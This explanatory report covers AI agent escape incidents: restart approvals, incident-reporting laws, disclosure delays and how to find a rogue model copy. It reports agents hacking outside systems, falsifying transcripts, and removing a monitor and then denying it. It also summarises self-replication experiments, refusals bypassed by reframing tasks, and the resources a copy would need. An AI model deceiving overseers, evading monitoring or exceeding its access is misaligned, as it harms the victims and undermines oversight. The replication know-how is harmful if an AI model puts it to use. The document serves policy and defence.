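Suppose another week of checks would hold up a tenth of a developer's research, while a second escape would stop all of it for two weeks. The developer would lose the equivalent of 0.7 days of research to the checks and 14 days to a second escape, so the extra week is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of another escape by more than 5 percentage points. If the checks held up all research, they would have to lower the chance by more than 50 points. These thresholds count only the developer's lost time. Including the harm to other organisations, which had no say in the decision, would justify waiting for a smaller reduction in risk.

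A company can keep its most dangerous work paused longest if it lets safer work resume separately, as OpenAI did in August. This works only if the safer jobs are properly isolated. In May, an agent doing an ordinary spreadsheet task probed the software store, so a harmless purpose isn't enough reason to let a job restart early.

### Who approves a restart

CISA tells responders to give senior leaders a list of completed steps, unfinished steps and remaining risks. Leaders then decide whether to reconnect to the internet, based on their confidence in the work. CISA warns that the investigation may turn up new tasks, so leaders should not treat a date set at the start as binding. After reconnection, staff should watch closely for weeks in case the attacker returns.

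OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. Both reviewed the repairs after July under what OpenAI calls its established governance process, but the company has not said who approved the restarts in August and October. Since November, every research job in which a model acts as an agent has needed an approved safety case, according to Raj. This lets the company refuse individual jobs, but OpenAI has not said who approves the safety cases.

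The team waiting to use a system should not approve its return, because the delay holds up that team's work. Whoever decides should ask how the agents reached each target, and whether someone has tried to do the same on the repaired system. In July, asking how the agents reached their targets would have led to the store's outside connections, which agents had been using for six weeks.

Leaders should also set the conditions for a restart before they are under pressure to resume. OpenAI says it will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company has not said what those improvements would be. Amodei wants American law to require a risk assessment before each new training run, and independent assessors inside AI companies. If those assessors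 could test the repairs, leaders would have evidence from people with no product to release.

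## Who must be told, and how soon?

Other people need to know what a developer's model did long before the developer is ready to resume work. A victim needs account names, times and network addresses to shut the agent out and save its own logs. If the agent exploited a flaw in someone's software, the maker needs a description of the flaw, usually in private, because announcing it before a fix exists helps other attackers. Police need to know because they can demand records that a private company can't. Governments and the public mainly need to know whether anyone is still in danger.

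Recent laws on advanced AI require developers to report some incidents to a government office, but leave any further disclosure to other laws or to the developer's judgement.

### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets deadlines of two to 15 days for these reports. The Code is voluntary, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and a company may show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

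Three American states have passed very similar laws: the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. They apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The other two take effect a year later, according to the law firms Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

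| Rule | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Recipient | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Yes; the European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that have signed the Code | The model's involvement in (a) serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, (b) a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights, (c) a death, or (d) other serious harm | (a) 2 days, (b) 5 days, (c) 10 days, (d) 15 days after learning of the model's involvement | Same as the Act | Yes, but voluntary |
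| California SB 53 | Developers above the computing threshold | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, police or another suitable authority | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | A critical safety incident, or facts that support a reasonable belief in one | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, as in California | No; starts 1 January 2027 |
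| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above the computing threshold | Facts that support a reasonable belief in a critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same imminent risks | The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General; for the 24-hour notice, as in California | No; starts 1 January 2027 |

All three states recognise the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or exfiltrates them, and this leads to a death or injury.
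- Loss of control of a model causes a death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm. The term means a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.
- A model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

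Theft of weights is therefore reportable in these states only if it injures someone or also involves that kind of deception. The Code doesn't require an injury. Its definition of exfiltration includes unauthorised access to weights in secure storage as well as their transfer, so it arguably covers an agent that opened the files but never copied them.

The Code's rule may be open to challenge. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident lists deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. It doesn't list cybersecurity breaches, and the Code gives the Act's definitions priority. A company could argue that a theft that has hurt nobody falls outside the Act, though it would look evasive if it had signed the Code. The rules are also unclear for a model that never goes on sale, like the research model behind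 most of the July agents. The Code covers a model's entire life cycle, but the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market.

### From suspicion to harm

Suppose that on 1 December 2026, day 0, a developer confirms that an agent left its sandbox and cannot rule out that the agent copied the weights. The developer has signed the Code, sells the model in Europe and is above the American computing threshold.

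The escape alone may be enough to start the Code's five-day reporting period. If the agent took over other machines, the developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach, whatever happened to the weights. If the agent did little outside the sandbox, the duty to report depends on the possible theft of the weights.

The Code covers cases where a company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused a breach. Strictly read, this covers doubt about what caused a known breach, not doubt about whether a breach happened. Even on a looser reading, a theft must be reasonably likely, not just possible. In the earlier calculations, a clean search left a 2% chance of theft when theft had seemed unlikely at the start, and a 17% chance when the agent held a login that could read the weights. A 2% chance is hard to call a reasonable likelihood, but a developer that ignored a 17% chance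 would be taking a legal risk as well as a safety risk.

The prudent course is to report by 6 December and list the weights as an open question. The Code allows this, since companies must state in the report what they don't yet know. They can leave the root-cause analysis for later, but must send an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

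The table follows the example as the developer learns more.

| What the developer learns | EU Code | California | New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December: the agent left its sandbox, and theft is possible | Report by 6 December if the escape was a serious breach or theft is reasonably likely | No duty, unless the deception rule applies | Not yet in force |
| 15 December: the agent did copy the weights, but nobody is hurt | Report by 20 December, or update the earlier report by its next deadline | No duty, unless the deception rule applies | Not yet in force |
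| 10 January: the stolen copy has seriously injured someone | Report the injury by 25 January, or by 20 January if the person died | Report by 25 January | Report by 13 January |
| 10 January: the copy also puts other lives in imminent danger | No separate emergency deadline | Tell a suitable authority within 24 hours | Tell a suitable authority within 24 hours |

The "reasonable belief" standard in the New York and Illinois laws lowers the amount of proof required, but the developer must still believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. A reasonable belief that someone stole the weights is not enough unless the developer also reasonably believes that the theft led to a death or injury, or that the event meets another definition of a critical safety incident.

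The 24-hour rule has a similar gap. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but most incidents count as critical safety incidents only after someone has been hurt. If a developer learned that a stolen copy of its model was about to attack a hospital for the first time, the rule as worded might not require a warning, unless the model had also deceived the developer. Any responsible company would call the police anyway, but the law should require it.

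### Could the July intrusion have been reportable?

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face intrusion. Booth wrote that the California and New York laws cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, told him that with such a high threshold, companies would report "only the most grievous incidents". Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version legislators first passed would have required disclosure, but that lobbying by OpenAI and others had weakened the law.

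Their criticism of the threshold is fair, although the laws are slightly broader than Booth's summary suggests. One injury can meet it if the injury results from stolen weights or loss of control, and the deception rule requires no injury.

That rule might cover some of what OpenAI's agents did. Some of the July agents falsified parts of their transcripts, and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not to provoke deception. The 6 October incident is a stronger candidate because nobody was testing the agent, which removed a monitor during ordinary coding work and then denied it. In both cases, it is hard to determine whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. California's law provides no way to measure that, and the developer makes the first judgement.

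Outsiders can't find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because California exempts incident reports from public-records requests. CalMatters (2025) notes that even the copies shared with legislators and the governor may leave out what companies call trade secrets. The state's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and will give only anonymous, combined information. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois' in 2029.

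California also protects employees who manage catastrophic risks if they tell the state's Attorney General or a federal authority that such a risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if no one has been injured yet. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that companies have no matching duty to report such a danger to the Office of Emergency Services, and that outside evaluators get no protection from retaliation. An engineer who reasonably feared what a stolen copy might do could therefore be legally protected for warning the state, even if the employer had no duty to report the danger.

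### Victims, suppliers and police

None of the reporting rules in the first table requires a developer to notify the organisation its agent attacked, the company whose software the agent exploited, other developers with the same weakness, or a foreign government whose systems the agent entered.

Other laws fill some of these gaps. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that loses control of personal data normally has 72 hours from learning of the breach to tell its data-protection regulator. But that duty usually falls on the victim, which may not know about the breach until the developer tells it. If the developer waits three weeks for a complete account, it also delays notice to the people whose data the agent took.

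In July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials. Anthropic had reached two of the three victims in its own case a week after it started reviewing old tests. These victims could begin checking their systems before the developer had worked out everything its model had done.

Suppliers also need to know early, including companies that run tests for developers. When Anthropic disclosed its three intrusions on 30 July, a contractor called Irregular was running such tests for several AI companies. According to the Associated Press, Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had also got online during an Irregular test and hacked another company, and Irregular attributed this to the problem Anthropic had described. Whether or not Anthropic's announcement prompted Meta's, a fault at a shared contractor matters to all its clients, so they should hear about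 it directly rather than from a competitor's website.

A victim can go to the police without knowing who attacked it. According to Booth, Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. That was sensible, since the police could start collecting evidence while the two companies investigated separately. But a developer can't treat a police report as its only notice. Wiley explains that in New York, a company that gives police the 24-hour warning must still report to the state office within 72 hours.

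### How long developers have taken

On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Australian health spending and drug subsidies. The Australian government said the agent had accessed no personal information. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event and 10 to 40 days after finding out. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced the incident on 24 September, after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Albanese said the company had taken too long, according to Associated Press.

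The rules in the first table would not have helped Australia much. If the access counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, a company following the Code would have had five days to report it to European officials. California's law would have required a report only if the incident met one of its four definitions, and that report would have gone to California.

Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the access. All the deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident or of its model's part in one, so a company that is slow to discover an incident can report it late without breaking the law. The Code partly deals with this by requiring companies to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. It is less clear whose knowledge counts. In June, some OpenAI staff knew about the agents' message board while the leaders responsible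 for incident response did not. A company should assume that the deadlines start when any employee understands what happened, because otherwise it will have a reason to keep warnings from the people who file reports.

A false tip that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted for the Philadelphia police shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Anthropic had asked the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and on 18 July it filled in a form about an unsolved murder. Nobody noticed for 72 days, but Anthropic disclosed it about 11 days after that. The website had marked the tip as spam, and the police never received it.

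Reporters seem to have forced Google's disclosure. In May, during tests run by Irregular, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies, one by guessing passwords and two by using credentials from a public repository. Google confirmed this on 18 September, at least 110 days later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. The confirmation doesn't show when Google learned of the hacks, or whether it had already privately told the victims or a regulator. If it had, they got the most important warning on time, but outside researchers and other developers using Irregular would have lost months in which to look for similar cases.

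The Canadian government learned of possible hacking attempts on Library and Archives Canada from Transluce, an outside research laboratory that evaluates AI systems. Transluce found traces of what it called "apparently failed rudimentary hacking attempts" from 28 May and 9 June, and told the government on 28 September, 123 days after the first attempt. It did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, but said the tactics matched other activity it had traced to the company's agents in the same period, Boston 25 News reported. The government said there was no sign of a compromise. OpenAI gave Canadian officials an initial briefing while it reviewed the findings.

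Transluce had no duty under these laws to tell anyone. Its warning was useful even though it didn't firmly identify a culprit, because it gave Canadian officials dates and a target to check against their own records. Transluce also found an attempt on the website of the US Education Department's civil rights office, apparently by OpenAI's agents, on the day that OpenAI disclosed its agents' unexpected use of other American government sites. Outsiders can find things a developer has missed or not yet announced, so developers need a public address for such reports and someone to read them. The California, New York and Illinois laws also let members of the public report incidents, but none of them requires officials to review those reports.

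### Tell people early, or wait for the facts?

Early notice matters most to victims because their evidence may not last. If Australia's health department kept its logs for 90 days, it would have had six days left to save the records of 18 June when OpenAI contacted it. Under the same 90-day limit, Canada's records of 28 May would have been deleted more than a month before Transluce called. A victim may also hold evidence that the developer needs. OpenAI could not confirm its link to the Hugging Face attack until Hugging Face recognised the credentials.

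A company can report an attack before it has all the facts and correct the report later. All the reporting rules except the AI Act on its own spell out how to do this. The usual argument for waiting is that early accounts are often wrong. For example, OpenAI first called the main model in the July attack a pre-release model and later said it had never intended to release it. But if OpenAI had waited for its full technical report before telling anyone, it would have missed every fixed deadline in the first table, including California's, because it published that report 38 days after the alert of 19 July. It told Hugging Face within a day of the alert and the public within two, which suggests that 72 hours is a practical deadline even for a complicated attack.

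Reporting too much could be a bigger problem than reporting too soon. If Anthropic had sent a warning for each of the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in its second review, nobody could have read them all. A developer should therefore wait to report until a person has confirmed that an agent entered or tried to enter a system without permission. It doesn't need to wait until it knows why, how far the agent got, or whether it took anything.

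Writing reports also takes time from people who are trying to stop an attack. The state forms require only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The Code's first report takes more work because it covers the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. Several governments may want separate reports about the same event. The state laws allow their agencies to accept an equivalent federal report instead, which would save work if the federal government created one. Until then, a company can have one person who isn't repairing systems write all the reports from the same set of facts.

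A public announcement may reveal an unfixed flaw to criminals, and a copy of the model running outside the company could read it and change its behaviour. These are good reasons to delay publishing technical details, but not for keeping the victim or the software maker uninformed. The developer can tell them privately, preferably by phone, because the agents may be able to read the victim's messages. In July, the agents stole credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging.

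Companies may also worry that an early statement will be used against them in court. The state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exception better protects a company that says it doesn't yet know whether its weights are safe than one that offers reassurance after a weak search. California's confidentiality rules make it easier to tell the state early, since the report won't become public on request. The state can still pass it to the federal government, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack.

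A developer should tell a victim as soon as it has confirmed that the agent contacted the victim's systems, and tell the software maker as soon as it can describe the flaw. It should inform regulators within five days, or within 72 hours where New York or Illinois law applies, even if it could argue that it has no duty to do so. The public announcement can wait until the victim has closed the way in, but the developer should set a deadline for it at the start. Otherwise the developer can always use the unfinished investigation to justify waiting another week, and the public may not find out until a journalist asks.

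## What can others do about a copy that may be running elsewhere?

If a copy of a model is running on someone else's computers, its developer needs help from cloud companies, other AI developers, websites that host models, and governments to shut it down. No such copy has been publicly confirmed. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, notes that AI agents have already broken out of their developers' systems and into other people's, but describes full escape as hypothetical. Developers and governments therefore have to plan from laboratory tests and exercises.

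### What a copy would need

The UK's AISI says an agent would need four abilities to replicate without help: obtaining its own weights, getting money or computing power, setting itself up on new machines, and keeping its access to them while avoiding recapture.

Getting enough computing power to run a large model is expensive but possible. Two H100 processors, a common type for AI work, rent for $5 to $8 an hour, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). A trillion-parameter model at four bits per parameter needs seven, which would cost about $420 to $670 a day. The copy would therefore need an income, a stolen payment account or someone else's machines.

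Criminals already steal this kind of access. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and a criminal group's software sent it full instructions for an attacking agent. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the instructions were for whatever model received them to find new targets, steal credentials and install software that earns cryptocurrency. The agent could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that it also had tools for finding more exposed AI services, which Symantec took as a sign of "a design meant to sustain itself". Symantec did not say how many victims the agent had successfully attacked.

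A copy could steal from many services. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores* (2026) reports that early in 2026, SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a program for hosting models. About half could take automated actions as well as write text. Many of these servers may be too small to run a stolen frontier model, but an agent could use the models already on them. It would keep the same notes and instructions but run on a different model, so a search for the stolen weights would miss it.

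### How far tests of self-replication have got

AISI tests the four abilities separately with a set of tasks called RepliBench, which includes passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. On 11 of the 20 tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Models were best at getting money and computing power, and weaker at setting up copies and keeping access to them.

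These tasks are simplified, and to replicate in the real world an agent would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. AISI says that even a perfect score would not prove a model could do this, or that it would try. By the end of 2025, AISI had seen no model spontaneously attempt to replicate.

Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, tested the steps together. They told an agent to break into a server through a flaw in its website, find a login, copy a model's weights onto it and start the model there. They counted an attempt as a success if the new copy answered questions.

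| Attacking model | Attempts, excluding refusals | Working copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open weights) | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 48 | 16 (33%) |

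The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own, so their results measure how well they could break in and install a model, not whether they could steal their own weights. Some models often refused. For example, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 of 124 attempts at the first server. But refusals were an unreliable defence, because the researchers could often avoid them by describing the task as a competition or a safety test.

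In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, and the new copy then attacked a machine in Finland. The model reached India after 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help.

The targets were easy. Each had a suitable processor, one simple flaw, no security software and a login stored where the agent could find it. The prompt gave the target's address. Air and colleagues think finding such machines on the real internet is probably the main obstacle. They stopped the chain after three copies, so they did not test whether a copy could survive an attempt to remove it.

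In work published on 12 October 2026, Anthropic used cheap Android television boxes with 1 to 4 gigabytes of memory to study whether copies could spread to much weaker machines. A 26-billion-parameter model had to be split across 15 boxes, while a 9-billion-parameter model could set itself up on eight of nine types of hardware. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, only GLM-5.2 completed the whole cycle of breaking in, installing a model and starting again, and it did so on simulated devices that required no login.

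Anthropic estimated that a network as large as Kimwolf, a real criminal network of hijacked devices, could hold about 133,000 copies of a small model. Together they would have the computing power of at most about 40 H100s, so they would be slow, but nobody could switch them all off at once. The estimate is rough, and Anthropic has not shown a model spreading among real household devices.

The newest evidence is about breaking into networks. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of the research section of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the Hugging Face attack, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

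The network had automatic protection but no security staff, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting point than AISI had intended. The result suggests that a copy of a current frontier model could steal access to far better-defended systems than Palisade's, but it doesn't show that the copy could stay there once people started looking for it.

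METR treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate kind of threat, which it calls rogue replication. The main difference from an ordinary intrusion is that defenders have to disable every copy. Air and colleagues' copies took 30 to 60 minutes each, while organisations took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to the security company Mandiant. At one new machine an hour, a single chain could reach 240 machines in ten days if it kept finding suitable ones, but nobody has shown that it could.

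### What a useful warning contains

A developer that can't rule out a theft should tell the people who might find the copy what to search for. Hugging Face's public announcement on 16 July didn't include anything they could search for. The table shows what a developer could send if a model with one trillion parameters were stolen.

| Include | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators of compromise | Account names, network addresses and file fingerprints, with dates and times | Search logs and stored files |
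| Size and hardware | One terabyte at full size, or 500 gigabytes at four bits per parameter; at least 13 or seven processors with 80 gigabytes of memory | Look for transfers and machines that are large enough |
| Smaller versions | Any small model trained to imitate it, with its size | Avoid searching only for large machines |
| Abilities | Which kinds of system it has broken into; whether it can create accounts or deceive people | Decide what to protect first |
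| Recognition | Known habits, and a contact who can test suspicious text | Check a suspected copy |
| Confidence | What the developer has confirmed, what it suspects and which logs are missing | Decide how much disruption a search justifies |

The entry on abilities should separate what the model did in the incident from what it did in tests. An agent that broke into a network without security staff may fail against a network with security staff, and a recipient that doesn't know this could take unnecessary measures.

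The developer should also say whether it suspects the model copied itself or a person stole it. A cloud company would look for the same files in either case, but if a person stole the model, police would also look for the thief. If the developer doesn't know, it should say so.

The full warning should go privately to organisations that can act on it, because criminals could use the information to look for an unguarded copy. It should include a date for the next update, so recipients know when to ask whether they can stop searching.

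### Recognising a model by what it writes

A developer can test whether its model probably wrote a piece of text by running the text through that model and through others. Each model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. If the developer's model consistently assigns the text a higher probability than the others do, that is evidence that it wrote the text.

The evidence is imperfect. The tester usually doesn't have the copy's instructions, which change what a model is likely to write. Models trained from the same checkpoint may write alike, and retraining a copy or telling it to write differently can change its style. The rerun test for hidden data in a model's answers won't work here because it needs the original prompt and the random seed. If the model is sold commercially, an ordinary customer may have used it to produce the text.

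In a wide search, even a test with a low error rate can flag mostly innocent accounts. Suppose one of 10,000 suspicious accounts belongs to a copy, and a test detects the copy 99% of the time but wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts. It would flag about 100 innocent accounts, so a flagged account would have only about a 1% chance of belonging to the copy. If the test wrongly flagged just 0.01% of the others, the chance would be about 50%.

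The same test works much better after other evidence has narrowed the search. Suppose stolen credentials or network addresses point to ten accounts, one of which belongs to the copy. A test with a 1% error rate would have less than a 10% chance of flagging any of the nine innocent accounts, and a flagged account would have about a 92% chance of being the copy. OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their two incidents through stolen credentials and similar traces.

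If the developer has never released the model, it may be the only organisation able to do the comparison. That was true of the research model in July, which OpenAI deactivated and encrypted. A developer that locks away a suspect model should therefore keep a secure way to run it on text that others send in.

### What cloud companies and other developers could do

Cloud companies could search for the signs that Air and colleagues list: large file transfers, unusual processor use, newly started model servers and machines scanning the network. They could then check who rented the machines, save a copy of the disks and memory, and suspend the account. They could also look for the stolen accounts or payment details listed in the warning.

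None of these signs is enough on its own, because many legitimate customers also move large models and start servers. The agents in Air and colleagues' tests used several transfer methods, and a search for just one would have missed some of the copies. The machines in their international chain came from three smaller providers, so a warning that reaches only the largest cloud companies could miss the places where a copy might run. Cloud companies, large or small, could not see a copy on hijacked household devices, so internet providers and device makers would have to look for those.

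Sites that host models could compare uploaded files, including those in private accounts, with the stolen model's fingerprint. Rounding the weights changes the fingerprint, so the sites should also compare the number and size of the model's layers, which normally stay the same. They should also look for notes and commands, since the July agents controlled hijacked servers through a public Hugging Face dataset. In Air and colleagues' tests, some agents downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the machine they were on, though no one had suggested it. If a thief uploaded a stolen model there, later copies could download it just as easily.

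Other AI developers could check whether a copy is using their models through stolen keys. They could also search their own systems for the same attack, because they may use the same contractors or software. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Members can use that agreement to pass on a warning, but the developer would have to contact companies outside the Forum separately. Competitors may hesitate to tell one another how their models work, but a developer could leave out its training methods and still send what others need for a search, which is the model's size, its hardware needs and the indicators of compromise.

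### Governments and the problem of attribution

Governments can demand records, warn operators of power and water systems, and contact other states. They may struggle to choose among these if they don't know who is behind an attack.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that the research organisation RAND ran over two months from spring 2025. In all, about 50 people, including current and former American officials, played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players learned only in the second half, set a week later, that AI agents acting on their own were responsible and had spread around the world.

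Before they knew that, the players' preferred responses depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to stop China from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in an international coalition against them. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to mobilise against China and cooperate with it at the same time.

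The players also looked for steps that would make sense no matter who was responsible. They suggested strengthening defences around critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They wanted a way to trace an agent to its origin or owner, and a private line to China set up before a crisis.

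The exercises can't show that any of these measures would work, because RAND invented the attack and told the players the answer halfway through. But the difficulty of attribution is realistic. An attack that looks automatic is not good evidence of a copy acting on its own. Criminals launched the agent Symantec described, even though it could act for 100,000 steps without approval. Canada's government, the European Commission and a British government department have also recently faced AI-assisted attacks, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

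A developer's warning could help a government avoid the wrong response. If officials already knew that a company might have lost a model, they would have a reason to consider a rogue AI in the first week and would know whom to ask about it. This is a strong reason for developers to tell them before any harm occurs, even though American state laws may not require it.

In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Either government could use it to tell the other that an attack may come from a lost model rather than a deliberate operation. The other government would still need evidence, because a government responsible for an attack could make the same claim. Both could check the claim against the indicators in a developer's warning. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when his country leads the G20 in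 2027, and hopes for a global agreement.

### Emergency plans

Researchers had proposed government emergency plans before the July intrusion. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended that the US government set up an AI emergency unit, a hotline staffed by people who understand AI threats, and regular drills. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It called for governments to track computing power and share more information, and for developers to practise their procedures for raising an alarm. Better records of who has large groups of processors would help more in a search for a big model than for a small one.

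China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, a national standards committee issued guidelines for companies that run generative AI services. The guidelines set four levels of severity and cover ten kinds of incident, including altered models and AI-generated cyberattacks. They divide incident handling into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery.

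Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, propose preventive additions to the first two stages. They want China to require developers to test for catastrophic risks and to commit in advance to specific safeguards they would apply if a model reached a dangerous level of ability. These requirements might make an escape less likely and give officials a record of the model's abilities, but they would do little to help find a copy that had already got out.

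### Extreme measures

If copies spread widely and did serious harm, governments might consider attacking the systems the copies depend on. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes three levels of response to an AI that deliberately resists control. The mildest includes closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The next would shut down networks and deny the AI computing power. The last would cut electricity and production, even though doing so would cause catastrophic damage.

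Gruetzemacher cites a 2025 study by Michael Vermeer of RAND that examined three global options, all of which have serious drawbacks:

- **An electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear explosion high above the ground could damage electronics over a huge area. It would also damage hospitals, power grids and the equipment defenders need, while copies elsewhere could survive.
- **An internet shutdown.** This would stop copies from reaching new machines or coordinating across the network. It would need cooperation from many countries and operators, and would cut off most of the people trying to respond. Copies could keep running on machines they already controlled.
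- **AI used against AI.** Defenders could send other AI systems to find and disable the copies. Those systems would have to be capable enough to succeed and reliable enough not to cause a second incident. They might also have to break into computers whose owners had not agreed.

Gruetzemacher warns that copies could lie dormant on scattered devices during a shutdown and start again when services return. A shutdown would therefore only delay them, and defenders would have to remove the copies before ending it. Losing digital systems could break supply chains, and losing power could stop medical equipment. He wants countries to prepare backup supplies of food, medicine and electricity, which would reduce the harm from a shutdown and make leaders more willing to order one if necessary.

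Nothing known about the July intrusion would have justified any of this.

### A false alarm or silence?

A false alarm wastes recipients' time and may lead a cloud company to cut off an innocent customer. If false alarms are frequent, people will start to ignore warnings. Staying silent gives a real copy more time to spread, and recipients may delete logs that a warning would have led them to keep. The right choice depends on how likely a theft is and how much recipients would have to do if warned.

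Suppose a developer asks 50 companies to search their records, and each spends 20 staff hours, for a total of 1,000 hours. If there is a 2% chance that a copy exists, the search is worth doing only if it would save more than 50,000 hours of work on average when a copy does exist. If the chance is 17%, that threshold falls to about 5,900 hours.

Replacing the 956 secrets that agents read at OpenAI would take an estimated 239 hours by hand. Warning 50 companies would take about 1,000 hours. If there is a 2% chance that a copy is running, and each victim would have as much work as OpenAI, the warning would have to prevent about 210 intrusions by the copy to save as many hours as it takes. At a 17% chance, it would have to prevent about 25. Asking only the four services that the agents had used would take 80 hours, so at a 2% chance it would have to prevent about 17.

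These figures leave out harm to the public, and including it would favour warning sooner. They still suggest that a developer should almost always contact the services its agents used, even when theft is unlikely. It should also warn cloud companies, hosting sites and other developers if the agent had a login with read access to the weights, or if important logs are missing. It should tell governments at that point too, and make clear that nobody has confirmed a theft.

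Disruptive action needs stronger evidence. A cloud company can save a suspicious machine's records after one good match, but it should normally have a second, independent match before cutting off a customer, unless the machine is attacking someone. A government should not shut down networks because of a match in writing style, which could easily be wrong.
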